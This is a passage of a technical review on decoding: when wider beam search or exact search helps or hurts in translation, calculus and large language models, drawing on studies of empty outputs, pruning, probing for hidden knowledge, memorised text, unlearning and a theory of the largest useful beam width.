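At a beam width of 5, r was 0.87, which takes about 14 per cent off the score. The penalty seems fair, since a translation that is much too short has probably left something out.

Yang, Huang and Ma then changed how the system scored candidates without changing the translation model. They trained a small extra network to predict the right length from the model's internal representation of the Chinese sentence, and used the prediction to penalise candidates that were too short. The new method scored 35.8 BLEU at widths around 15 and 36.2 at widths around 40, compared with 32.9 for the default method at width 5. So wide beams could supply better translations, but the raw probabilities had ranked other candidates above them.

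Wider beams can cause problems besides length. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that, in models that translate between many languages, wider beams sharply increased the number of translations in the wrong language. A model asked for German might produce English or the source language. The first token in the wrong language had a low probability, but the ones after it were so predictable that the whole sentence could outscore a proper translation. A narrow beam is more likely to drop such a sentence at the start.

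Results for newer models are mixed. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta with 3.3 billion parameters, at beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A width of 7 always raised the average probability of the output compared with greedy decoding, but only about half of the 124 languages it translated into from English benefited from a beam that wide. In a separate analysis of 364 language pairs, the wider beam raised probability more, but quality less, for target languages with less text on the web. A plausible explanation is that the model's probabilities are a poorer guide to quality in the languages it has learned least well, so finding a more probable translation there does little to improve it.

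In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeated Koehn and Knowles's tests with Llama 2 models fine-tuned to translate German into English. They concluded that the beam problem may not apply to large language models. In their main comparison, a beam of width 5 scored 41.6 BLEU and low-temperature sampling scored 39.2. On a metric that compares meaning rather than wording, the two nearly tied, at 83.9 and 83.5. This comparison is weak evidence about wide beams, because many of the older models also did well at width 5.

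### Finding the most probable translation

These studies all inferred the model's ranking from what beams of different widths returned. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the top-ranked translation directly. There are far too many possible translations to score each one, but their algorithm can skip nearly all of them without risk of missing the top-ranked one.

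Exact search relies on log-probabilities being negative, so the score of a partial translation falls with every token added. Suppose a beam search has already found a complete translation with a score of −10. A partial translation at −10.5 can't finish above −10, so exact search drops it and every translation that begins with it. Unlike beam search, exact search drops a partial translation only when it can't beat the best complete one found so far. It extends one partial translation as far as it can before trying the next, and whenever it finds a better complete translation, the rest must beat that score instead. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Stahlberg and colleagues, in later work, usually found the top translation after examining fewer than a million states, which is very few for a space of this size.

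Stahlberg and Byrne applied exact search to a transformer that translates English into German, using all 2,169 sentences of a standard news test.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Searching perfectly for the model's most probable output made the translations much worse. For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, that output was empty except for the token that marks the end.

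Stahlberg and Byrne call every miss in the table a search error, even when the missed output, the one the model rates most probable, is a bad one. In the example with five answers, the search error made the model miss a correct answer, but most of the misses here did no harm. The beam of width 10 never returned an empty translation, so it must have missed the top output for every sentence where that output was empty. These sentences account for about nine in ten of its misses. Where the top output had words in it, greedy decoding missed it about 45 per cent of the time and the beam of width 10 about 12 per cent. The beam of width 10 therefore found many real translations that greedy decoding had missed, although BLEU rose by only one point. A beam of width 100 took ten times as long as one of width 10 and still missed the top output for 53.6 per cent of sentences.

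In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) gave a different model a Chinese headline to translate, about a bombing in Thailand. The model's probability for an empty translation was about 1 in 2,700. Its best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Samples from this model would hardly ever be empty, but the empty translation can still rank first because there is only one way to write nothing, while the many acceptable translations each get a small share of the probability.

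This also explains why narrow beams avoid empty translations. An end token with a probability of 1 in 2,700 is unlikely to be among the ten best first tokens, so a beam of width 10 drops it immediately. A beam of several hundred may keep it, and the scores of the real translations then fall below its own.

Other networks had the same problem. The most probable output was empty for 47.7 per cent of sentences with an older recurrent network and for 25.8 per cent with a larger transformer that Stahlberg and Byrne's group had built for a competition. The problem was worst for long sentences. With the original transformer, the most probable output was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

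### Once the length is right

If length were the only problem, correcting it should show how well the model can do with exact search. Stahlberg and Byrne tried several ways to correct it. Length limits make exact search much slower, so they used only part of the test set and gave up on any sentence that took more than a day.

They first required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the original. This ruled out empty translations, but many of the new ones were only 0.3 to 0.5 times the original length. The model generally assigned higher probabilities to shorter outputs, and the empty translation was the extreme case.

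They then required exact search to produce translations of a fixed length. When that was the length of the translation from the beam of width 10, exact search and the beam both scored 37.0 BLEU. When it was the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, although no real user could supply that length in advance. With length normalisation, exact search scored 36.4 and the beam of width 10 scored 36.3. Without any correction, exact search scored 27.2 on the same sentences.

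Once length was controlled for, exact search did no better than a beam of width 10. For this model, a wider beam had no better translations to find at the top of the ranking, at least as measured by BLEU. Better ones may have ranked lower, which seems to be where Yang, Huang and Ma's rescoring got its improvements. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that translation models of the time needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", and that length normalisation doesn't fix the underlying fault.

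### Why narrow beams work so well

If perfect search gives bad translations and a narrow beam gives good ones, the narrow beam must itself contribute to their quality. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) tried to explain how. They looked at the surprisal of each token, which is its negative log-probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. An empty translation consists of a single token with very high surprisal, while a good translation usually spreads its surprisal more evenly.

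They then wrote greedy decoding as a perfect search for a different goal:

score = log P(answer) − λ × Σ (u − u_min)²

Here u is the surprisal of the token chosen at each step, u_min is the lowest surprisal available at that step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the formula gives ordinary exact search. Meister and colleagues proved that as λ grows without limit, the best answer becomes the one greedy decoding returns. A similar formula for sets of k answers gives beam search of width k. In effect, a narrow beam penalises any answer that includes a very improbable step, even if that step leads to a better total.

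They connect this with the uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics, which holds that people prefer sentences that spread information evenly. In "the family that you cook for", the word "that" is optional, but it signals that a clause is coming, so the next word carries less information. On this view, narrow beams do well partly because they favour the sort of text people like.

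To test the idea, Meister and colleagues added several penalties of this kind to ordinary beam search and translated 1,000 English sentences into French. The table gives BLEU at each width. Its last row shows the penalised version that held up best at width 500.

| Scoring | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 36.4 | 36.3 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
| Length normalisation | 36.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 35.1 |
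| Surprisal penalty | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 36.4 |

The penalties removed nearly all of the fall, which supports the explanation. But length normalisation removed most of it too, without measuring surprisal, so much of the benefit may come from avoiding short outputs. The penalties that measure evenness most directly, such as the variance of the surprisals, did worst. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because those penalties don't penalise high surprisal itself. The proof doesn't show why the resulting text is good, because they designed the penalty to reproduce whatever greedy decoding chooses. The safer conclusion is that narrow beams exclude answers containing very improbable steps, and that in translation such answers are often bad.

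When a narrow beam, such as one of width 5, finds a correct translation, this shows that the model gave it a fairly high probability at every step, but not that the model ranked it above every other possible output.

### Exact search in LLaMA-7B

Yoshida and colleagues also applied exact search to a general-purpose model, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 1, after devising a way to fit the search into the memory of a single graphics card. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of the 1,000 chatbot-style instructions they used. The figure was lower for two versions of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, at 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco.

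But the fine-tuned models' most probable responses were sometimes odd in other ways. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's most probable response was often a piece of the user's prompt. The most probable responses made most sense when the question had one short answer, such as a request for a fact. Empty responses were more common for open-ended requests.

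Yoshida and colleagues argue that this needn't be the model's fault. Suppose a small share of training examples, ε, contain one of ten equally likely useless outputs, and the rest are good. If a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, a perfectly trained model will rank a good one first as long as ε is below one third. But if there are 2^100 equally likely good ways to write a scientific paper's abstract, each has a probability of about 1/2^100, while each useless output has a probability of ε/10. A useless output then ranks first unless ε is below 10/2^100, or about 8 × 10^−30, so even one bad example in a trillion would be far too many. Yet sampling from this model would produce a good abstract nearly every time.

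Even without bad data, the most probable outcome can be quite unlike the typical ones. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) points out that if a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which nobody would expect to see. When the most probable outcome holds only a tiny part of the total probability, very small errors in the model's estimates can determine which outcome comes first.

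"Model error" can therefore mean either that a model fails the user or that it has learned its training data badly. A model that ranks an empty translation first fails the user, but it may have learned its data very well. In open-ended tasks, the top-ranked answer is a poor guide to what a model can do. Yoshida and colleagues found good text ranked just below the bad top answers. When they fixed the output length and searched exactly, their translation and story-writing models nearly always produced fluent text, provided that the length was enough for a full sentence. With LLaMA-7B, they guided a beam of width 5 with a classifier trained to recognise good responses. Human raters preferred its outputs to those of ordinary beam search in 55 per cent of cases and the ordinary ones in 30.5 per cent. The classifier had learned from a separate model's judgements, so the improvement cannot be attributed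 to LLaMA-7B alone.

As far as Yoshida and colleagues knew, no one had run an exact search on a model this large before, and they couldn't afford to try the largest public models. In their tests, fine-tuning made it much rarer for the most probable output to be empty. It may be rarer still in the assistants of 2026, which have had far more fine-tuning, but results from three small models from 2023 are weak evidence either way.

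### An audit of the calculus model

Calculus avoids some of these difficulties, because a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the integration model that Lample and Charton had released. The model had solved nearly all of the original test integrals, but it often failed on much simpler ones. For example, it could integrate 26x⁴², but its top answer for 88x⁴² was 8x⁴³ instead of (88/43)x⁴³.

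They also added together functions that the model could integrate. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so someone who can integrate each part should be able to integrate the whole. The table gives the percentage of problems, with coefficients a and b between 1 and 100, on which no candidate was correct.

| Problem | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·x⁴² | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
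| a·e^(bx) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| a·tan(bx) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
| Sum of two solved validation problems | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Sum of four solved validation problems | 79.2 | 69.0 | 52.5 |
| Sum of two solved powers of x | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Sum of three solved powers of x | 99.5 | 97.5 | 91.3 |

Longer candidate lists always helped here, but by very different amounts. A list of 50 removed every failure on a·x⁴² but less than a tenth of the failures on sums of three powers. The exponents in those sums went as high as 1,000, while 99.4 per cent of the positive integers in a sample of the training data were between 1 and 100, so large numbers may have added to the difficulty. However, the model had integrated each power correctly on its own.

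To find out whether the search was to blame, Welleck and colleagues widened the beam to 500 on the exponential problems, a·e^(bx). The failure rate fell to about 3 per cent, but many of the correct answers were near the bottom of the list, with tiny probabilities. The top candidate had an average probability of about 0.92, compared with about 0.0000035 for the 500th.

The 0.92 is an average over all the problems with a correct answer somewhere in the list. Judging by the failure rates, the top candidate was correct in roughly 70 per cent of them, so the average doesn't measure how confident the model was in its wrong answers. The problems with no correct candidate among the 500 give clearer evidence, because the top answer was always wrong. Its average probability was 0.94, which leaves at most 0.06 on average for all the correct forms together. Splitting the probability among equivalent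 forms therefore can't explain these failures, and a better search would still have returned a wrong answer.

The same held for problems more like those in the training data. Welleck and colleagues took problems from Lample and Charton's forward validation set and, where the model's top candidate was wrong, compared its probability with that of the stored solution. The model gave the stored solution a lower probability in 91.6 per cent of these failures, so perfect search would not have fixed them. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because they checked only the stored solution and the model might have given a higher probability to another way of writing it.

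The search was a minor cause of wrong top answers and a somewhat larger cause of correct answers missing from lists of ten. Where all ten candidates were wrong, the stored solution scored below the tenth candidate in 65.2 per cent of cases. In the other 34.8 per cent, it scored well enough to belong on the list, but the search had dropped it.

### Whether checking candidates counts as solving the problem

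Welleck and colleagues conclude that a large search hides a model's deficiencies. In their view, a model that gives a correct integral a probability of a few in a million hasn't learned to integrate that function, even if a program can find the answer in a list of 500 candidates.

A reasonable reply is that the checking program contributes no solutions of its own. A student who writes down several possible integrals, differentiates each one and keeps the one that works has solved the problem, and teachers recommend this method. If the model and the checker together solve 97 per cent of the exponential problems, then for most practical purposes those problems are solved. The order of the candidates only affects how long the checking takes. The extra time can be substantial, since checking 3,000 sums of powers took about five minutes with one candidate each and more than two hours with 50.

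Both sides can accept all of the numbers but disagree about whether a low-ranked correct answer shows that the model has learned something. That depends on how easily guessing could have produced the answer. The integral of a·e^(bx) is (a/b)·e^(bx). Suppose that a model always gets this form right and copies a and b correctly everywhere except in the divisor, where it guesses a number from 1 to 100. Fifty different guesses would fix half of its failures, and 100 would fix all of them. The real model's failures fell by about half with 50 candidates and by about nine tenths with 500. Its list of ten did better than such guessing, but the longer lists are weak evidence that it had learned anything beyond the general form. On a·x⁴², ten guesses at the coefficient would fix about a tenth of the failures, but the model's ten candidates fixed 87 per cent. In that case the reply seems right that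 the model had most of what it needed and its ranking was slightly off.

The reply doesn't explain the sums as well. If poor ranking were hiding a general ability to integrate in the model's weights, the correct answer should have appeared among the 50 candidates for many of the sums of powers, as it did for single powers, but it appeared for few. An engineer could write a program that splits each sum, sends the parts to the model separately and adds the results. That system would solve the sums, but the rule for sums would be in the program and not in the model's weights.

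No program can confirm that a translation is right, so the candidates have to be ranked instead. When they are ranked by the model's raw probability, a wider beam can make the result worse. The calculus model also gave high probabilities to wrong answers, but the checker rejected them. This difference explains much of the contrast between translation and calculus.

Welleck and colleagues audited only integration, but Lample and Charton's largest gain was on second-order differential equations. If the same pattern holds there, much of that gain came from the checker picking out answers that the model had ranked too low. But those equations have more equivalent solutions, so search errors may matter more for them.

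## Tests in which the model is known to have held the answer

When a wider search finds a correct answer, the model may already have held it, or the search may have made enough guesses to hit it by luck. The calculus audit could not fully separate these explanations, because nobody knew beforehand what the network had learned about a given integral. Some experiments address this by using evidence from outside the search that the model held the answer. Researchers damage a model that used to answer correctly, use text known to be in the training data, or read the network's internal state. Then they check whether wider decoding recovers the answer.

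These are the most direct tests of latent capability. Wider decoding recovers most memorised text and many of the answers that greedy decoding loses after the model is damaged, but it misses some facts that can be read from the network's internal state.

### A model with half its weights removed

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero so that it takes less memory and compute to run. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether pruning erases answers or only makes a model less likely to give them. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, without retraining it. They used WANDA, a method that chooses which weights to remove based on each weight's size and the strength of the signals passing through it. They tested the original and pruned models on questions in nine languages. Each prompt included a passage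 containing the answer, and any output that contained the reference answer counted as correct.

The comparison of decoding methods used 100 questions per language, or 900 in all. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, a net loss of about 82 questions. With ten samples per question, coverage fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent, or about six questions. With a beam of width 5, coverage fell by 2.9 points, or about 26 questions. The pruned model could still produce nearly as many correct answers as before, but greedy decoding returned fewer of them.

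The pruned model failed 560 questions under greedy decoding. A beam of width 5 recovered 20.2 per cent of these, and ten samples recovered 30.2 per cent. Ten samples take about twice the compute of five beams, so the difference doesn't show that sampling is better.

We also can't assume that the original model held the answers to all 560. It got about 478 of the 900 questions wrong, so pruning may have caused as few as 82 of the failures. Over five random seeds, sampling recovered 31.4 per cent of the pruned model's failures but only 19.5 per cent of the original model's, which serve as the control. The new failures were easier to recover than the old ones, when they should have been harder if pruning had mostly erased answers.

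This difference may also arise because pruning flattened the model's probabilities, which would make the samples more varied and more likely to hit the right phrase in the passage by luck. The ranks of the lost answers suggest that this is not the full explanation. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still chose it from four options. In those cases, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17. A beam of width 5 keeps a token ranked third or fourth for at least one step.

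Recovery varied widely between languages:

| Language | Greedy accuracy | Coverage, 5 beams | Coverage, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 39% | 55% | 74% |
| Russian | 28% | 49% | 60% |
| Arabic | 36% | 49% | 57% |

Sampling recovered 59 per cent of the greedy failures in Swahili but only 12 per cent in Bengali and Telugu. Wen and colleagues think pruning may really have destroyed more of the answers in languages like these, especially where the tokenizer handles the script poorly. The multiple-choice results for Bengali suggest otherwise. The pruned model could still choose the answer but no longer write it for 50 per cent of the Bengali questions that the original model had answered in both formats, the highest figure they report.

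The multiple-choice test is probably the weaker of the two. Its wrong options came from other questions, so the right option may often have been the only one that appeared in the passage. A model could then choose correctly without understanding the question.

The scoring also exaggerates some of the losses. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The test marks the second answer wrong, although it is true but vaguer. Adding one worked example to the prompt to show the model what sort of answer to give shrank the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Some of the improvement from drawing ten samples may therefore come from producing the expected wording.

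Even so, the study is good evidence that a drop in greedy accuracy can greatly overstate how much a damaged model has lost. The model kept an ability to find an answer in a passage, but it was never tested on recalling a fact from memory. The result also depends on model size. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning hurt multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as open-answer accuracy, which looks more like real loss.

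### Whether the first token makes the cut

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on questions they had to answer from memory. Giving a model the first token of the correct answer and letting it continue greedily corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens.

The first few letters of a name rule out most other names, so a model given them as a cue could sometimes infer the rest. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with wrong ones that suggested the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, which suggests that they held some information about the answer beyond what the cue supplied. Most of the errors that the cue fixed also disappeared when the models received no cue but reasoned in writing before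 answering.

The cue fixed about two thirds of the errors when the model had ranked the correct first token second to fifth, and under a third when it had ranked that token below the top thousand. A beam of width 5 keeps the top five tokens at the opening step, so it has a fair chance of listing the answers in the first group, but no practical beam is wide enough to keep a token ranked below the top thousand.

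Keeping the right opening also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer will score highest. When Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without using the correct answer, accuracy rose very little because the models still scored their own wrong openings higher. For this kind of error, a modest beam should raise coverage much more than top-1 accuracy.

### Answers that a thousand samples never contain

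Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a group of facts that lie further out of reach. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For each question they collect many candidate answers, pair every correct candidate with every wrong one, and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K depends on how we score the candidates. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. It can be the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, or the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may use anything inside the network. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a candidate answer is correct from the network's internal activity as it processes the question and answer. If the internal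 score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked three of them correctly, the "True" test five, and the probe all eight.

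The full experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per question and added the true answer if it was not among them. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap varied widely by model, at 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

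For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 per cent when counting only cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 0.01.

The table shows what this means for accuracy, averaged over the three models.

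| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| One sample at random | 13.3% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 32.0% |
| Any correct answer among 1,000 samples (coverage) | 44.3% |

An answer with a probability of only half a per cent has a 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so picking the most probable sample should come close to a perfect search. This method beat greedy decoding by only 1.1 points. A wider beam ranked by the model's own probabilities could therefore hardly have done much better on these questions, and most of the failures were model errors rather than search errors.

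Coverage was twice the greedy accuracy, but it is an unreliable measure of knowledge here. It includes many correct answers that even the probe could not pick out, some of which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to guessing. It also leaves out the 9 per cent that the probe would have picked if the model had produced them.

A beam has an advantage over sampling here because its sequences are all different, whereas a thousand samples contain many repeats. A beam of width 1,000 could therefore list an answer with a probability of one in a million, if few others scored higher. It would still rank that answer near the bottom, so something like the probe would have to pick it out. Gekhman and colleagues used only sampling, so a natural next experiment would be to combine a very wide beam with a probe.

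Whether the model "knew" these facts is open to dispute. The probe is given the true answer to score, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The probe also has its own weights, trained on roughly 2,000 other questions. But it is only a linear classifier, and its training questions did not include the test facts, so it can't have supplied them itself. It also hadn't simply learned to favour probable text. Its examples of correct answers were ones that greedy decoding had returned, so that preference would have lowered the scores of answers the model never produced.

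The results are therefore good evidence that the weights hold information about these answers. That is enough for a latent capability if we define capability by internal computation, but if we define it by outputs, an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts is unavailable for most purposes.

This is compatible with the pruning result. The answers that pruning displaced had ranked first in the original model, and most seem to have dropped only a few places. Many of the questions in *Inside-Out* concern obscure facts, and their answers may never have ranked near the top.

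### The same gap in larger models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for this kind of gap in much larger models, using only their outputs. They tested the models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model encodes a fact if it can usually supply it when given the text just before it in the article, and knows the fact if it can usually answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model might complete a passage about the band Oasis with the name of the club where they first played, but fail when asked which band played its first show there.

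GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The preceding text may also contain clues to the answer. Still, the models clearly held many facts that they failed to give when asked directly.

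Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they encoded but did not otherwise recall. A wider beam searches further down a fixed ranking of answers, while written reasoning changes the text the model works from and so can change the ranking. Reasoning therefore seems more promising for an answer that starts near the bottom.

### Using samples to predict what fine-tuning will teach

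How quickly a model learns a fact in later training can also be evidence that it already held the fact. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested this with medical codes. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of symptoms and signs, gives each term an identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They drew 50 samples per term from Llama-3.1-8B and classed a term as latent if at least one sample had the right identifier. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 pairs of terms and identifiers for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data.

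The model got 2.8 per cent of the identifiers right before training and had learned 71.9 per cent by the end. It needed 2.9 epochs on average to learn a latent term and 11.4 to learn any other. By the last epoch it had learned 98.4 per cent of the latent terms and 69.7 per cent of the rest. It took about one epoch to learn terms for which more than a tenth of the samples had been right.

Random guessing would explain few of the correct samples. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so 50 random guesses would include the right one for about 0.3 per cent of terms, or about two of the 800. Judging from the averages, about 60 terms were latent. A more serious possibility is that common codes are both easier to guess and easier to learn, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and identifiers appear in medical literature and databases. After the adjustment, the model still learned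 latent terms at about 2.7 times the rate of the others.

A second experiment used the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes and proteins. The model was trained on 400 pairs of terms and codes, then tested on unseen pairs. Of the 379 unseen terms it initially got wrong, it got 22 right at some point, and nearly all of the improvement was among the 40 or so latent terms. Training on other pairs could hardly have taught the model these codes, so it probably held them already.

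This result may reflect how Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi counted successes. They tested the model after every epoch and counted a term as a success if it was correct even once. During training, the model also lost, at least temporarily, 24 of the 43 gene codes it had got right at the start. If each round of training reshuffles the top few candidates, a code that was already near the top will probably come first in at least one of 20 tests. That would still show that the code was near the top, as the 50 samples had indicated, but not that the model had learned to use it reliably.

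### Memorised text

Researchers can measure directly whether a model holds a memorised text. As in the *Great Gatsby* example, they can compute the exact probability that the model will continue a training passage word for word, without running a search. They can then check whether beam search finds those words.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each prompt was 50 tokens long and the target was the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing the target. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 1.61 per cent of passages were extractable word for word by exact calculation. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61 per cent, and a beam of width 20 found 1.42 per cent. Of the roughly 161 extractable passages, the beam therefore missed about 19 and greedy decoding missed about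 100.

Exact matching misses copies that differ by a comma or a spelling. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token changes, the rates rose to 1.62 per cent for greedy decoding and 2.57 per cent for beam search. On 5,000 newer Wikipedia articles, the rates were close to zero, and the few hits were stock phrases that older pages already contained.

Sampling would need around 100,000 attempts per passage to reliably estimate a probability near one in a thousand, while beam search uses about as much compute as 20 attempts. The comparison slightly favors beam search because it gives only a lower limit on the probability, but a lower limit is enough to show that the model holds the text.

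Widening the beam further made few additional passages extractable. Cooper and colleagues compared widths of 20, 30 and 40 for Llama 2 models on *Winnie the Pooh*. Going from 20 to 40 nearly doubled the running time. It raised the number of extractable passages, out of 6,152, from 962 to 988 with the 70-billion-parameter model and by at most three with the smaller models.

A short calculation explains why. For 50 tokens to have a joint probability of 0.001, their probabilities must average about 0.87:

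0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.87

A token ranked R-th has a probability of at most 1/R, because the tokens above it are at least as likely and the total can't exceed one. If n of the 50 tokens rank R-th or lower, the passage has a probability of at most (1/R)^n. To meet the standard of 0.001, a passage can therefore have at most nine tokens that aren't the model's first choice, and at most two outside its top ten. Because almost all of its tokens rank near the top, even a modest beam will usually keep it.

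The hidden facts in *Inside-Out*, by contrast, have short answers, and one very improbable token is enough to keep the search from finding them. A small gain from extra width on memorised text means that the search has already found nearly everything above the chosen threshold, whereas on obscure facts it may mean that the answers are too improbable for either width to find.

### Facts that unlearning was meant to remove

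Unlearning is further training intended to make a model forget particular material, such as private details or copyrighted text. Developers usually check it with greedy decoding, which can't distinguish between a fact the model has forgotten and one that has become its second most likely answer.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained models on the details of 400 invented people until the models could reproduce every answer exactly, so they had certainly held the facts. The researchers then applied several standard unlearning methods. In one test, they ran a beam search on an unlearned model and measured how close its best candidate came to the value the model was supposed to have forgotten. At widths of ten and above, the beam search came closer than the same number of random guesses. Traces of the information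 had therefore survived, but this result does not show that the search recovered the value itself.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead used repeated sampling on questions about invented authors. Their score is roughly the share of questions for which at least one sample reveals the fact. The score rose steeply between one sample and 128 for nearly every unlearning method, and they conclude that most unlearning only hides information.

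Their own control, a model trained without the authors in question, weakens that conclusion. It had nothing to forget, yet its score rose from 0.169 with one sample to 0.622 with 128, through lucky guesses or lenient marking. The model that had seen the facts and never unlearned them reached 0.886. Five existing unlearning methods scored between 0.55 and 0.84 with 128 samples. Only the excess over 0.622 is evidence that a model kept anything, so the test supports the conclusion for only the three methods that scored higher than the control.

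A very low score is also hard to interpret. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method repeatedly samples from the model and trains it against any information that leaks. The resulting model scored 0.041 with 128 samples, far below the model that had never seen the authors. A model with no information about an author should still guess right occasionally. One that almost never does has probably learned to avoid the true answer, which it could only do if its weights still held some information about it.

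## Theory of when a wider beam helps and when it stops helping

Two papers present theories meant to predict when widening a beam helps. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, study how a noisy scorer selects among candidates. The more candidates it compares, the more chances it has to give a wrong one the highest score. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, study whether the correct answer stays in the beam until it is finished.

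Both results are limited in scope. Dalal and colleagues derive a largest useful beam width, but under their assumptions exceeding it does no harm. He and colleagues prove that beam search can need far fewer samples than drawing whole answers, but their main guarantee covers only answers that greedy decoding would also find if it had the model's exact probabilities.

### A formula for the largest useful beam

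Dalal and colleagues analyse a single cut in a beam search over reasoning steps, where n candidates compete. Candidate i gets the score

R_i = μ_i + ε_i

Here μ_i is the candidate's true quality and ε_i is a random error. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every candidate. Exactly one candidate is correct. The wrong candidates all have the same true quality, and the correct candidate's quality is higher by Δ. The ratio Δ/σ measures how well the scorer distinguishes the correct candidate from a wrong one.

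On average, a wrong candidate's error is zero. But the correct candidate has to beat the luckiest of n − 1 wrong ones, and the luckiest of many draws is usually well above average. For normal errors, the highest of n − 1 wrong scores exceeds the average wrong score by about

σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

where log is the natural logarithm. The correct candidate gets only one draw, so it has no such bonus. Dalal and colleagues call the bonus overestimation bias. It grows slowly, from about 2.3σ with 15 wrong candidates to 3σ with 90 and 3.7σ with 1,000.

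As long as the bonus is smaller than Δ, the correct candidate's expected score is higher than that of the best wrong one. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

largest useful pool = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In Dalal and colleagues' version of the search, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so the pool contains k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of the largest useful pool, rounded down. When Δ/σ is 1, the largest useful pool is about 2.6 and the width is 1, which means no search. The pool rises to about 16 and the width to 4 when Δ/σ is 2.33, and to about 91 and 9 when it is 3. Raising the ratio from 2.33 to 3 makes the scorer less than a third better but the largest useful pool nearly six times as large, so Dalal and colleagues advise developers to improve the scorer before widening the beam.

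They use the formula to explain why, in their experiments, wider beams helped with a process reward model but not with the generating model's own probabilities. But they did not measure Δ/σ for either scorer, and they say neither Δ nor σ is directly observable. They suggest looking at how close the top scores are, or comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems.

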